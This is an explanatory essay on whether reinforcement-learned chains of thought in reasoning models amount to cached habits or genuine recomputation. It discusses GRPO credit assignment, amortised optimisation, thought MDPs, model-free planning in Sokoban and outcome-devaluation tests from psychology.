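# Reinforcement-learned reasoning strategies as cached habits

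## Reasoning models, caching and recomputation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The approach became standard for hard problems in mathematics and programming after OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R-series. People often describe these models as "thinking" about each problem instead of reciting a stored response.

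That description rests on an older distinction between two ways of finding a good action. Caching, also called amortisation, means doing a computation during training and reusing its result, or an approximation of it, in similar situations. Recomputation means working out at the time of use, from the facts at hand, which action serves the goal.

Whether a reasoning model resembles a commuter driving a habitual route or a visitor planning one from a map depends a good deal on how training produces the chain of thought. The commuter has driven to the office for years and makes each turn without thinking about where it leads. The visitor, going to the same office, plans a route from the car's present position. On an ordinary morning both arrive on time, and a passenger might not be able to tell them apart. If the bridge is closed, the commuter may well drive up to the barrier, while the visitor,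 who has heard about the closure, plans a way round.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining. A neural network takes in a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent model family pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.

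This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may answer it or continue the exam with more questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and recorded which of them answered. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question given on its own, and it did better when a few lines of text framed the exchange as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Before any reinforcement learning, all the base models could solve some of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3-Base even wrote "wait" and "Aha" in the middle of its solutions.

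A chain of thought helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but each new token depends on all the text before it, so a result written down at one step is available at later ones. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the field, defines test-time reasoning similarly, as generating intermediate tokens, which the user may or may not see, before giving an answer. Users first got chains of thought with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write them without being asked because they have been trained further with reinforcement learning.

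Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Liu and colleagues describe how it applies to text. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible next token given the state. Reasoning tokens and answer tokens are both actions, and this scheme does not distinguish between them.

The reward usually depends on the outcome alone. A program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against test cases, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a model can produce candidate solutions at scale and a deterministic checker can score them without a human judge. Developers can also reward each step separately,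 which is called process supervision, but then they need a way to judge the steps.

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward covered only correctness and format, which required the reasoning and the answer to be in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek prescribed no reasoning method because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches, though the reward did not directly target these.

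### How GRPO changes the model

The algorithm behind that result is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, about the same size as the model being trained, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

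An update runs as follows. The model receives a question $q$ and writes $G$ attempts, which differ because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. The checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ so that every token of the attempt becomes more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

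$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of attempt $i$, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the attempt. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the parameters to raise that token's probability fastest. Versions used in practice also limit how far one update can shift the policy, and some penalize drift from a reference model.

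DeepSeek's researchers sampled sixteen attempts per question. If four are right, the group mean is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a right attempt gets the same +0.75, whether it is part of the decisive step, a slip that the model later corrected, or filler. It is as if the commuter had learned the route from trial drives marked only "on time" or "late", and had become a little more likely to repeat every turn of the punctual drives, including unnecessary detours. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team argue in *FIPO* (2026) that this uniform credit limits performance because it does not distinguish logical turning points from trivial tokens.

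Even though every word in an attempt gets the same credit, some words become more likely and others less. Suppose that six of the sixteen attempts open by defining variables, three of them right and three wrong. That opening receives 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +1.5 and becomes more likely, while the other openings together lose the same amount. If all sixteen attempts had opened that way, the positive and negative credits would have cancelled. The gain in a single group may be luck. But the model picks its opening at random, so the luck evens out over many groups, leaving the opening's average effect on success across the problems that the network treats alike. The Qwen team report, from their own earlier work, that the trained model's next-token probabilities match the base model's at more than 98% of steps, so the changes are confined to a small number of tokens.

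When all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this effect in training with groups of eight and found that hard prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model never reaches the right answer to any of its problems, there is no reward signal and reinforcement learning cannot improve it. The method strengthens ways of writing that the model already produces occasionally.

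The formula above omits two divisions in the original GRPO. The first divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in the example turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the differences between the popular variants to this standard deviation. Liu and colleagues remove the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. They also remove the second division, by the length of the attempt, which penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Some of the growth in response length during training may therefore come from the arithmetic of the update rather than from better reasoning.

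### Direct and amortised optimisation

The commuter and the visitor correspond to a distinction that Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, has done most to bring into discussions of AI safety. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) presents it academically, and Millidge's later essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* presents it more informally.

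Direct optimisation searches for the best action in the present situation $s$, at the moment when the agent has to act:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid s, a\,\right]$$

Amortised optimisation searches for parameters $\phi$ of a function that maps situations to actions, and it judges them by their average result over a whole collection $D$ of training situations:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\,r \mid s, a\,\right]$$

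(Both are simplified. Millidge and colleagues write them using probability distributions over whole courses of action, and add a term that favours variety.) The two differ in when the maximising happens. The visitor maximises in the car, for this trip only. The amortised agent does all its maximising during training and afterwards only evaluates the function it has learned, as the commuter does at each junction.

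The two approaches have different weaknesses. A chess program that searches ahead needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, and it improves with more time, with no obvious limit. A program that learns to map positions straight to moves would have to see millions of games, and in an unfamiliar position it plays only as well as it generalises from those games. Search is harder when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent can see only some of the facts. Travel on real roads also has these features, which is one reason few people plan every journey from scratch.

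In these terms, GRPO is amortised optimisation. It updates the model to increase the value of the second formula, with the training questions as $D$ and the outcome reward as $r$. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 updates on 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The developers did this once, and every later use of the model draws on the result.

Many strong systems combine caching with recomputation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the later EfficientZero search ahead from the current position, but they use a learned policy to choose which moves to consider and a learned estimate of a position's worth to avoid playing every line to the end. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) combines the two in a single procedure, in which an amortised part supplies a first guess and an iterative part refines it. Similarly, an experienced driver starts out on the usual route and reaches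 for the map at a "road closed" sign. Millidge thinks people in general work like this, running on autopilot for familiar tasks but able to plan when a task is new and matters enough.

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) cites the resource-rational view that extra computation is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and resources used. A simple, frequent operation such as counting should therefore need little extra computation. But a cached answer can save computation and still be wrong, and in that study frequency alone did not produce a good shortcut. Over repeated games, the model's direct answers became more confident but less accurate, and they still depended most on the latest letters.

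### Caching instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having only because it leads to something else. For a driver, a left turn at the bakery is worth making only because it leads to the bridge, and the bridge is worth crossing because the office is on the other side.

The visitor can work out the value of the turn by tracing those links on the map, or can store the value. Reinforcement learning standardly represents this value with the Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. An agent with a model of its surroundings can calculate that figure by working back from later states. Or, as Millidge and colleagues describe, the agent can train a network to output the figure directly from the state and the action. It then has a value for the turn without having to trace the links between the turn and the office.

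GRPO stores no such numbers, only probabilities, but the effect can be much the same. A move that has usually come before success becomes more likely, and the model can make it without representing what the move is for. In Millidge's account, an amortised agent repeats and generalises the behaviour that led to reward in training, rather than aiming at reward when it acts. Instrumental value is cached when the agent pursues a means that has usually led to reward without checking whether it still does. When the bridge closes, the left turn immediately loses its value, but the commuter is still just as inclined to make it. Psychologists test for habit in animals in much the same way, by removing the value of a result after training and watching whether the behaviour continues.

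A cached policy can still respond differently to different conditions, because it takes the whole situation as its input. A commuter who has driven through enough winters may have one stored response for dry roads and another for snow. Whether a cached value misleads after a change depends on whether the stored mapping responds to the fact that changed.

### The recomputation claim and the thesis

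The recomputation claim is that reasoning at the time of use frees a model from such caches. A model that answers at once has only its stored mapping to use, but one that first writes out the facts of the problem and works out what would follow from each option can drop a familiar means that no longer serves the end. Millidge comes close to this view in a footnote, where he treats chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimisation or planning. The extra computation also looks like that of recomputation, since the model generates its reasoning anew in every episode. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks requiring tool use over several steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote between 3.0 and 5.1 times as many tokens per episode with reasoning switched on.

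According to the thesis under examination, the text is new each time, but training on outcome rewards has cached the reasoning strategies themselves: how to open, which method to try first, when to stop and check, and which words to use when changing course. Similarly, after hundreds of trips in strange towns, the visitor always unfolds the whole map, looks for the motorway first and traces the last mile twice, because planning that way has usually led to a punctual arrival. The visitor works out a new route each time, using a stored method. Millidge and colleagues' term "amortised plan" fits the extreme case. It means a learned mapping from a situation to a whole sequence of actions, which they compare to the fixed action patterns that biologists describe in animals. In 2020 they knew of no established algorithm of this kind. A reasoning model that went through the same series of moves with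 little regard to the problem would behave like an amortised plan, even though it still chose its tokens one by one.

One reply is that a stored procedure can respond fully to the facts. Long division is a stored procedure that gives the right quotient even for numbers nobody has divided before. A visitor who always looks for the motorway first will still see the closed bridge and plan around it.

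The thesis therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is only that training shaped how the model reasons, which a defender of recomputation can consistently accept. The strong reading is that the model will keep starting solutions, checking its work and choosing methods as it did in training on problems where this no longer helps, and that its written reasoning will not correct this even when the prompt contains the facts that make the strategy useless.

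## Why a trained chain of thought can be called a policy

The argument that training stores a model's ways of reasoning has three premises:

1. Each token in a chain of thought is an action, which the model chooses on the basis of the question and everything it has written so far.
2. Training on outcome rewards makes an action more likely in a given context if attempts containing it have tended to succeed, and less likely if they have tended to fail.
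3. After training the parameters stay fixed, so the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next token.

If all three conditions hold, a trained reasoning model has a policy, which is a stored map from contexts to next thoughts, shaped by past success. Developers normally fix the parameters before releasing a model, so the doubtful points are whether a thought is really an action and whether reward strengthens thoughts in the way the argument requires.

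### Thinking as a kind of action

Unlike a move in a game, a line of reasoning changes nothing outside the model and brings no reward, so it is not obvious why an algorithm that only strengthens rewarded behaviour should produce any reasoning. Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* using the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later and 81% as much if it comes two steps later.

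Their thought MDP adds a set of thought states $\mathcal T$, a set of thought actions $\mathcal C$, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step the agent takes one action of either kind:

$$\pi:\ \mathcal S\times\mathcal T\;\to\;\Delta(\mathcal A\cup\mathcal C)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of probability distributions over the available actions. An ordinary action can change the environment and earn a reward, but it doesn't change the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state, earns no reward and uses up a step, so it can help only by changing what the agent does afterwards. The value $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in environment state $s$ and thought state $\tau$ and follows policy $\pi$.

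In a language model, the environment state is the question plus any text that counts towards the grade, and the thought state is the text that the grader ignores. In DeepSeek-R1, the thought state is whatever the model writes between its reasoning tags, so whether a word belongs to the thought or the answer depends on where it appears.

Hanna and Corrado make three simplifying assumptions. They assume that thought actions have predictable effects, which is true of language models because writing a token just adds it to the text. They also assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think only to delay a penalty, and that the agent can always reach some reward from where it is.

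Their Proposition 4 is that an optimal policy never takes thought actions. If a policy takes $k$ thought actions in state $s$ before acting from thought state $\tilde\tau$, its value is $\gamma^k v_\pi(s,\tilde\tau)$. The agent could take the same ordinary action at once and get the full $v_\pi(s,\tilde\tau)$, which is larger when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the original policy is not optimal.

This ideal agent, however, already has the right action stored for every state. An ideal language model of this kind would immediately begin the correct answer to any question. Real networks have limited capacity, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that this may make thinking more useful, because an agent could apply its existing abilities to tasks it has never seen or has forgotten.

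Theorem 5 concerns an agent that is still learning. It uses policy iteration, a procedure that works out the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats. A thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ has the value $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. The procedure selects it only if that is more than the value of any ordinary action, including the one the agent currently takes, so:

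$$v_\pi(s,\tau)\;<\;\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau')\;\le\; v_\pi(s,\tau')$$

The agent learns to choose a thought only if it already does better in the thought state that follows. Hanna and Corrado describe the policy as a collection of sub-policies, one for each thought state, and thinking as a way of choosing among them. The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the improvement must also outweigh the delay. The agent stops thinking when another thought would add less value than it would lose through delay.

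They illustrate this with ten states in a row, a reward at the right-hand end, and two thought states. In the first thought state the agent always walks left, away from the reward, and in the second it always walks right. The discount factor is 0.9. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first thought state has learned to switch to the second and then walk right. After four rounds it walks right directly when near the reward but still thinks first when far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

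Thinking in a thought MDP need not involve working anything out. The agent in this example never compares left with right during an episode. Policy iteration makes that comparison during training, and the agent then carries out the result, first as "switch, then walk" and later as "walk". If someone moved the reward to the left-hand end without retraining the agent, it would still walk right, whether or not it thought first.

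### What thinking is worth to a language model

To see whether language models meet the condition in Theorem 5, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven of them sums of five four-digit numbers. In one test, the models had to answer directly. In the other, the prompt already contained the partial sums. For example, 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 was followed by 8599 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, then 13536 + 6482 + 6850, then 20018 + 6850, leaving the model only the last addition. Every model did better with the partial sums. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 7.2% to 71.2%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 0.9% to 95.2%.

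The models did not write the partial sums themselves, and Hanna and Corrado did not then train the models. The experiment therefore shows that a better thought state exists and that these models can use it. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning would lead them to write it, which the experiment did not test but which fits what happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The figures for the smallest Qwen model also give an idea of how much thinking is worth. With a discount of 0.9 per step, answering at once has a value of 0.072, and thinking for $n$ steps first has a value of $0.9^n \times 0.712$. Thinking is therefore better for up to 21 steps, where its value is 0.078, but not for 22, where it is 0.070. The partial sums in the example contain 38 digits, so if every digit were a token and every token a step, writing them out would be worse than answering at once.

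Developers commonly train reasoning models with a discount factor of 1, so delaying a reward does not reduce its value. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make this assumption when they derive GRPO's update from the general theory of reinforcement learning. Under it, any improvement in accuracy justifies any number of thinking steps. The proof of Proposition 4 also fails, because $\gamma^k v_\pi(s,\tilde\tau)$ now equals $v_\pi(s,\tilde\tau)$, and an agent that thinks first does just as well as one that acts at once. The agent in the row of ten states could switch thought states a thousand times before walking to the reward and still get the same return. Unless developers add a penalty for length, the reward gives a model no incentive to drop an unnecessary line of thought, which may contribute to overthinking.

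Hanna and Corrado ran reinforcement learning on a toy problem in a five-by-five grid. The agent can step in four directions or output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. They first trained a small network to imitate an agent that headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left corner after a B, and switched between the two corners at random. Then they rewarded the network for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The pretrained network learned this fastest when it could output letters. Without letters it learned much more slowly, and networks with no pretraining learned nothing. The pretrained network without letters used its own moves as cues, so after two or three steps down it tended to continue towards the lower right.

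Letters made up about 30% of the agent's actions at the start of training and about 15% at the end, or roughly two per 14-step episode. When the researchers watched a trained agent, it output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. It had learned a two-letter script in which each letter triggered a stored skill. The script suits the task, but the task never varied, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would drop a letter that had stopped helping.

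Something similar seems to happen in full-sized language models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a direct mode that goes straight to the answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three of these models on mathematics problems in direct mode only. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. In its original thinking mode, the same model scored 74%.

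To find out where the gain came from, the researchers identified a small part of the network's internal activity that differed between the two modes. When they replaced that part in the trained model with the original model's corresponding activity, 75% of the gain disappeared. Replacing a control part of the same size removed 22%. A single GRPO update also moved the model's activity towards the thinking mode. This effect came from the reward signal, since it vanished when the researchers shuffled the advantages among the attempts at each question. Here reinforcement learning mostly brought back a way of reasoning the model already had, which is consistent with Theorem 5. But Qwen3 had learned to think in earlier training, so the experiment does not explain how that way of reasoning first arises.

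### How a useless phrase can gain credit

Thoughts can therefore behave like actions. The premise about reward is harder to assess because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Mishra and colleagues prove that this follows from having a single reward at the end and no discount, which makes the remaining reward the same at every position in the attempt.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed. The mean reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. Some stock phrase, say "Let us look at this carefully", occurs in three of the successes and one of the failures. Its average advantage is

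$$\frac{3\times 0.5-1\times 0.5}{4}=+0.25$$

and the phrase becomes more likely, even if all four attempts would have ended the same way without it. If it had occurred in two successes and two failures, its average advantage would have been zero.

Uneven splits like this are common. If a phrase has no effect on the result and occurs in four of the eight attempts, it will appear in exactly three successes about 23% of the time. It will appear in exactly one success just as often, in which case the update makes the phrase less likely.

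Over many groups these pushes cancel out. Suppose that at a certain point $s$ in an attempt, the choice of next token $a$ makes no difference to the result. The average advantage $\bar A$ is then the same for every token the model might have written there, and the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\bar A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]=\bar A\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\bar A\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

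Probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. Mishra and colleagues use this identity to justify subtracting the group mean. It also applies to a phrase that tends to appear in attempts that are already going well, because any other phrase at that point would have received the same credit.

Uniform credit is therefore unbiased, but it can be very noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the credit for a token into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens. In a long attempt, the second part varies far more than the first, so the update for a token with little influence is almost entirely noise. Removing some of this noise seems to help. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the credit for tokens whose probability is unstable under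 changes to the prompt that should not matter. On two small Qwen3 base models, this method beat GRPO on every benchmark metric reported.

A useless phrase can still become a habit, because luck may not even out before training ends. If a run of lucky groups spreads the phrase to nearly every attempt, its credits cancel and little remains to remove it. The same process in biology is genetic drift, in which a neutral gene can spread through a whole population by chance. The division by length in the original GRPO formula can also protect padding in wrong answers, because it reduces the penalty on each token.

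The most important route for the thesis is generalization from hard problems to easy ones, which does not depend on luck. A phrase such as "let me check that" may help with hard problems. Because the network does not keep separate probabilities for each problem, learning to use the phrase there also makes it more likely in similar contexts in easy problems, where it achieves nothing. The update is then right on average over the training problems but wrong for some individual problems, as one would expect of a cached value.

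Mishra and colleagues suspect that GRPO favours templates. They suggest that it strengthens successful sequences as whole units, which might explain why trained models reproduce familiar patterns of reasoning but struggle to combine them in new ways. They did not test this. They measured the updates to a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and found that these changed the parameters in only about two independent directions at a time, whether the groups had two, four or eight attempts. A model could still learn flexible reasoning from many such updates.

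### Does reward strengthen what succeeded?

A stranger finding casts doubt on the same premise. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so right and wrong attempts were equally likely to be rewarded. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the effect was weak or absent in two other model families and mostly disappeared on problems from a newer competition.

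The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test (contamination). Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The second is clipping, which limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. With the usual 20% limit, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so habits that are already strong have more room to grow. The third is that stronger models can gain even from random rewards.

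Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the first two explanations are incomplete. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and they calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their experiments, clipping instead made the model's outputs more predictable. By contrast, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers while punishing right ones made performance collapse.

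Reward seems to strengthen what succeeds when the problems are new and the model can't already solve them easily. But reward is not the only influence on the final policy. Some of a trained model's fixed ways of reasoning may be habits from pretraining that the update sharpened whether or not they worked. This changes the thesis's account of where such habits come from, but not its claim that the model has them.

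### Is the conclusion trivial?

One can accept everything so far and still object that calling a chain of thought a policy doesn't show whether the model is reciting or planning, because the word applies equally to both. Any neural network with fixed parameters maps inputs to outputs, so every network that writes text has a policy, including a base model before any reinforcement learning. A chess program that searches millions of positions also has one, if the whole program is treated as the map from inputs to outputs.

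This is correct, and it means that the argument on its own supports only the weak reading of the thesis, that training shaped how the model reasons. The strong reading needs a further claim about what the map depends on. In Hanna and Corrado's notation, the probability of the next thought $c$ is $\pi(c\mid s,\tau)$. For a pure template, the question hardly matters:

$$\pi(c\mid s,\tau)\approx\pi(c\mid\tau)$$

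Each thought then follows from the previous thoughts $\tau$, whatever the problem is. But a model often copies facts from the question into its reasoning, and these can influence later steps through $\tau$. At the start of the reasoning $\tau$ is empty, so it is easier to see there whether the question makes a difference.

Learned policies can fall at either end of this range, even for the basic choice of whether to think. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a model that could answer any question with or without thinking. Its developers hoped GRPO would teach it to think only about hard questions. Instead, the model soon stopped thinking about any question, even the hard ones. The developers blame GRPO's reward attribution, which does not separate the tokens that select a mode from the reasoning tokens.

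Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, had more success with simulated navigation, puzzles and a robot arm. Their agent has a fast network that handles familiar tasks well and a slower planner that handles all of them. A separate policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, is given a measure of the fast network's uncertainty and chooses between the two. It did better than always reacting or always planning in all five environments. It planned less often when planning used more resources and when more of the tasks were familiar. When the fast network also learned from the planner's output, planning eventually stopped, much as thinking did in the row of ten states. Without the measure of uncertainty, the agent's average score in a box-pushing puzzle fell from −24.3 to −73.9.

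However, the policy hardly adapted the length of its plans. As the planning cost rose, it planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan for. A policy can thus adapt only some of its choices to the circumstances, and the same may be true of a reasoning model that picks a suitable method and then runs a pointless check.

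### Stored procedures and stored conclusions

A second objection is that the argument does not distinguish stored conclusions from stored procedures. A stored conclusion is an answer or decision that the model produces without using the facts that would justify it. A stored procedure is a series of steps that takes those facts as input. In the earlier example, a model that has memorised the total of the five numbers, 26,868, has a stored conclusion, while a model that adds the first two numbers, copies out the rest and repeats has a stored procedure. If 5709 becomes 5710, the procedure gives 26,869 and the memorised answer is wrong. Both models are policies with fixed parameters, and both may rely on memory for small sums such as 8 + 7.

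*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) presents a philosophical defence of stored procedures. Kempt and Lavie argue that a model can acquire reasoning as a behaviour by imitating people who reason successfully, and that this still counts as reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information. People also often know how to do something without being able to state the principles behind it. Kempt and Lavie accept that such reasoning is brittle, since a model without common sense may not notice a wrong step and then carry the error through to its answer.

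This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that stored reasoning must give stale answers. It is less effective against the strong reading, because using a procedure depends on a judgement that the procedure suits the problem. Suppose that the question is 5709 + 2890 + 4937 − 2890 − 5709. Adding from left to right gives the right answer, 4937, but anyone who looks at the whole line first can see that the other numbers cancel. Or suppose that the question is only whether a long sum is odd or even, so that the last digits are enough. A model that works through the full addition in both cases responds to every number in front of it, yet its choice of method may be entirely cached. What it has stored is the instrumental value of the method: adding from left to right has usually led to reward. (Whether a model could choose its methods without relying on yet another stored method is a separate problem.)

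### Planning inside a model-free network

The strongest evidence that a policy can do more than repeat what worked comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play it. The network had only the board and the rewards, with no built-in search procedure or explicit model of the game. It could update its internal state several times before each move.

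The best version solved 99% of new levels. It had trained with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven. Trained networks did about 5% better on harder levels when the researchers made them wait a few steps before their first move, as if the extra computation had helped them plan. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they choose to judge planning by behaviour.

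Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of a network of the same type. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence actions. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

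The researchers then changed the plans directly. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in at most 34%. This is good evidence that the plans control behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since worked out much of how such a network represents its future moves and builds a plan.

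The Sokoban network has fixed parameters, and rewards shaped everything it does, yet it works out a route from the current board, so an agent can have a policy and still recompute. Hanna and Corrado point out that this planning happens within the policy's own computation, whereas thoughts in a thought MDP are actions that the policy selects. A reasoning model might do both, by planning internally before it writes its next line of reasoning. Whether it does is an open question, and Bush and colleagues say they have not shown that a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

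Even this planner may have cached its goal. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear and the network adapts its plan. These tests changed the layout that determines the best route, but the goal was still to push boxes onto targets. A network that replans around a new wall might keep pushing boxes onto targets long after doing so stopped earning a reward.

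## What distinguishes a habit from a skill or a sensible default

Psychologists call a behaviour a habit when a cue triggers it and it continues even after its result is no longer worth having. The Sokoban network would have a habit in this sense if it kept pushing boxes onto targets after this stopped earning a reward. Nobody could tell from ordinary levels, because a good planner pushes boxes onto targets too. Researchers had the same difficulty with rats, and solved it by changing the value of the result and watching what the rats did next.

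### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

The standard test for a habit, outcome devaluation, comes from the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn to stop by tasting the unpleasant food. It has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it already knows, that pressing produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

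After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the food they no longer want.

A companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the food attractive but breaks its link with the lever, for instance by delivering pellets just as often when the rat does nothing. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, a study of how the two kinds of control fit together, describes habitual actions as insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. A person fails the devaluation test by driving to the office on a public holiday, and the degradation test by still pressing the button at a crossing where the lights now run on a timer.

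### Overtraining in people

If repetition turns actions into habits, long practice should make people insensitive to devaluation too. One small experiment had found this effect, but de Wit and colleagues then failed to produce it in five experiments between 2011 and 2016.

In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student, and counted how often the student still pressed the pedal for that side. Two more experiments used a loud noise and a points game, and the last two repeated the design of the successful study, in which people pressed keys to earn snacks.

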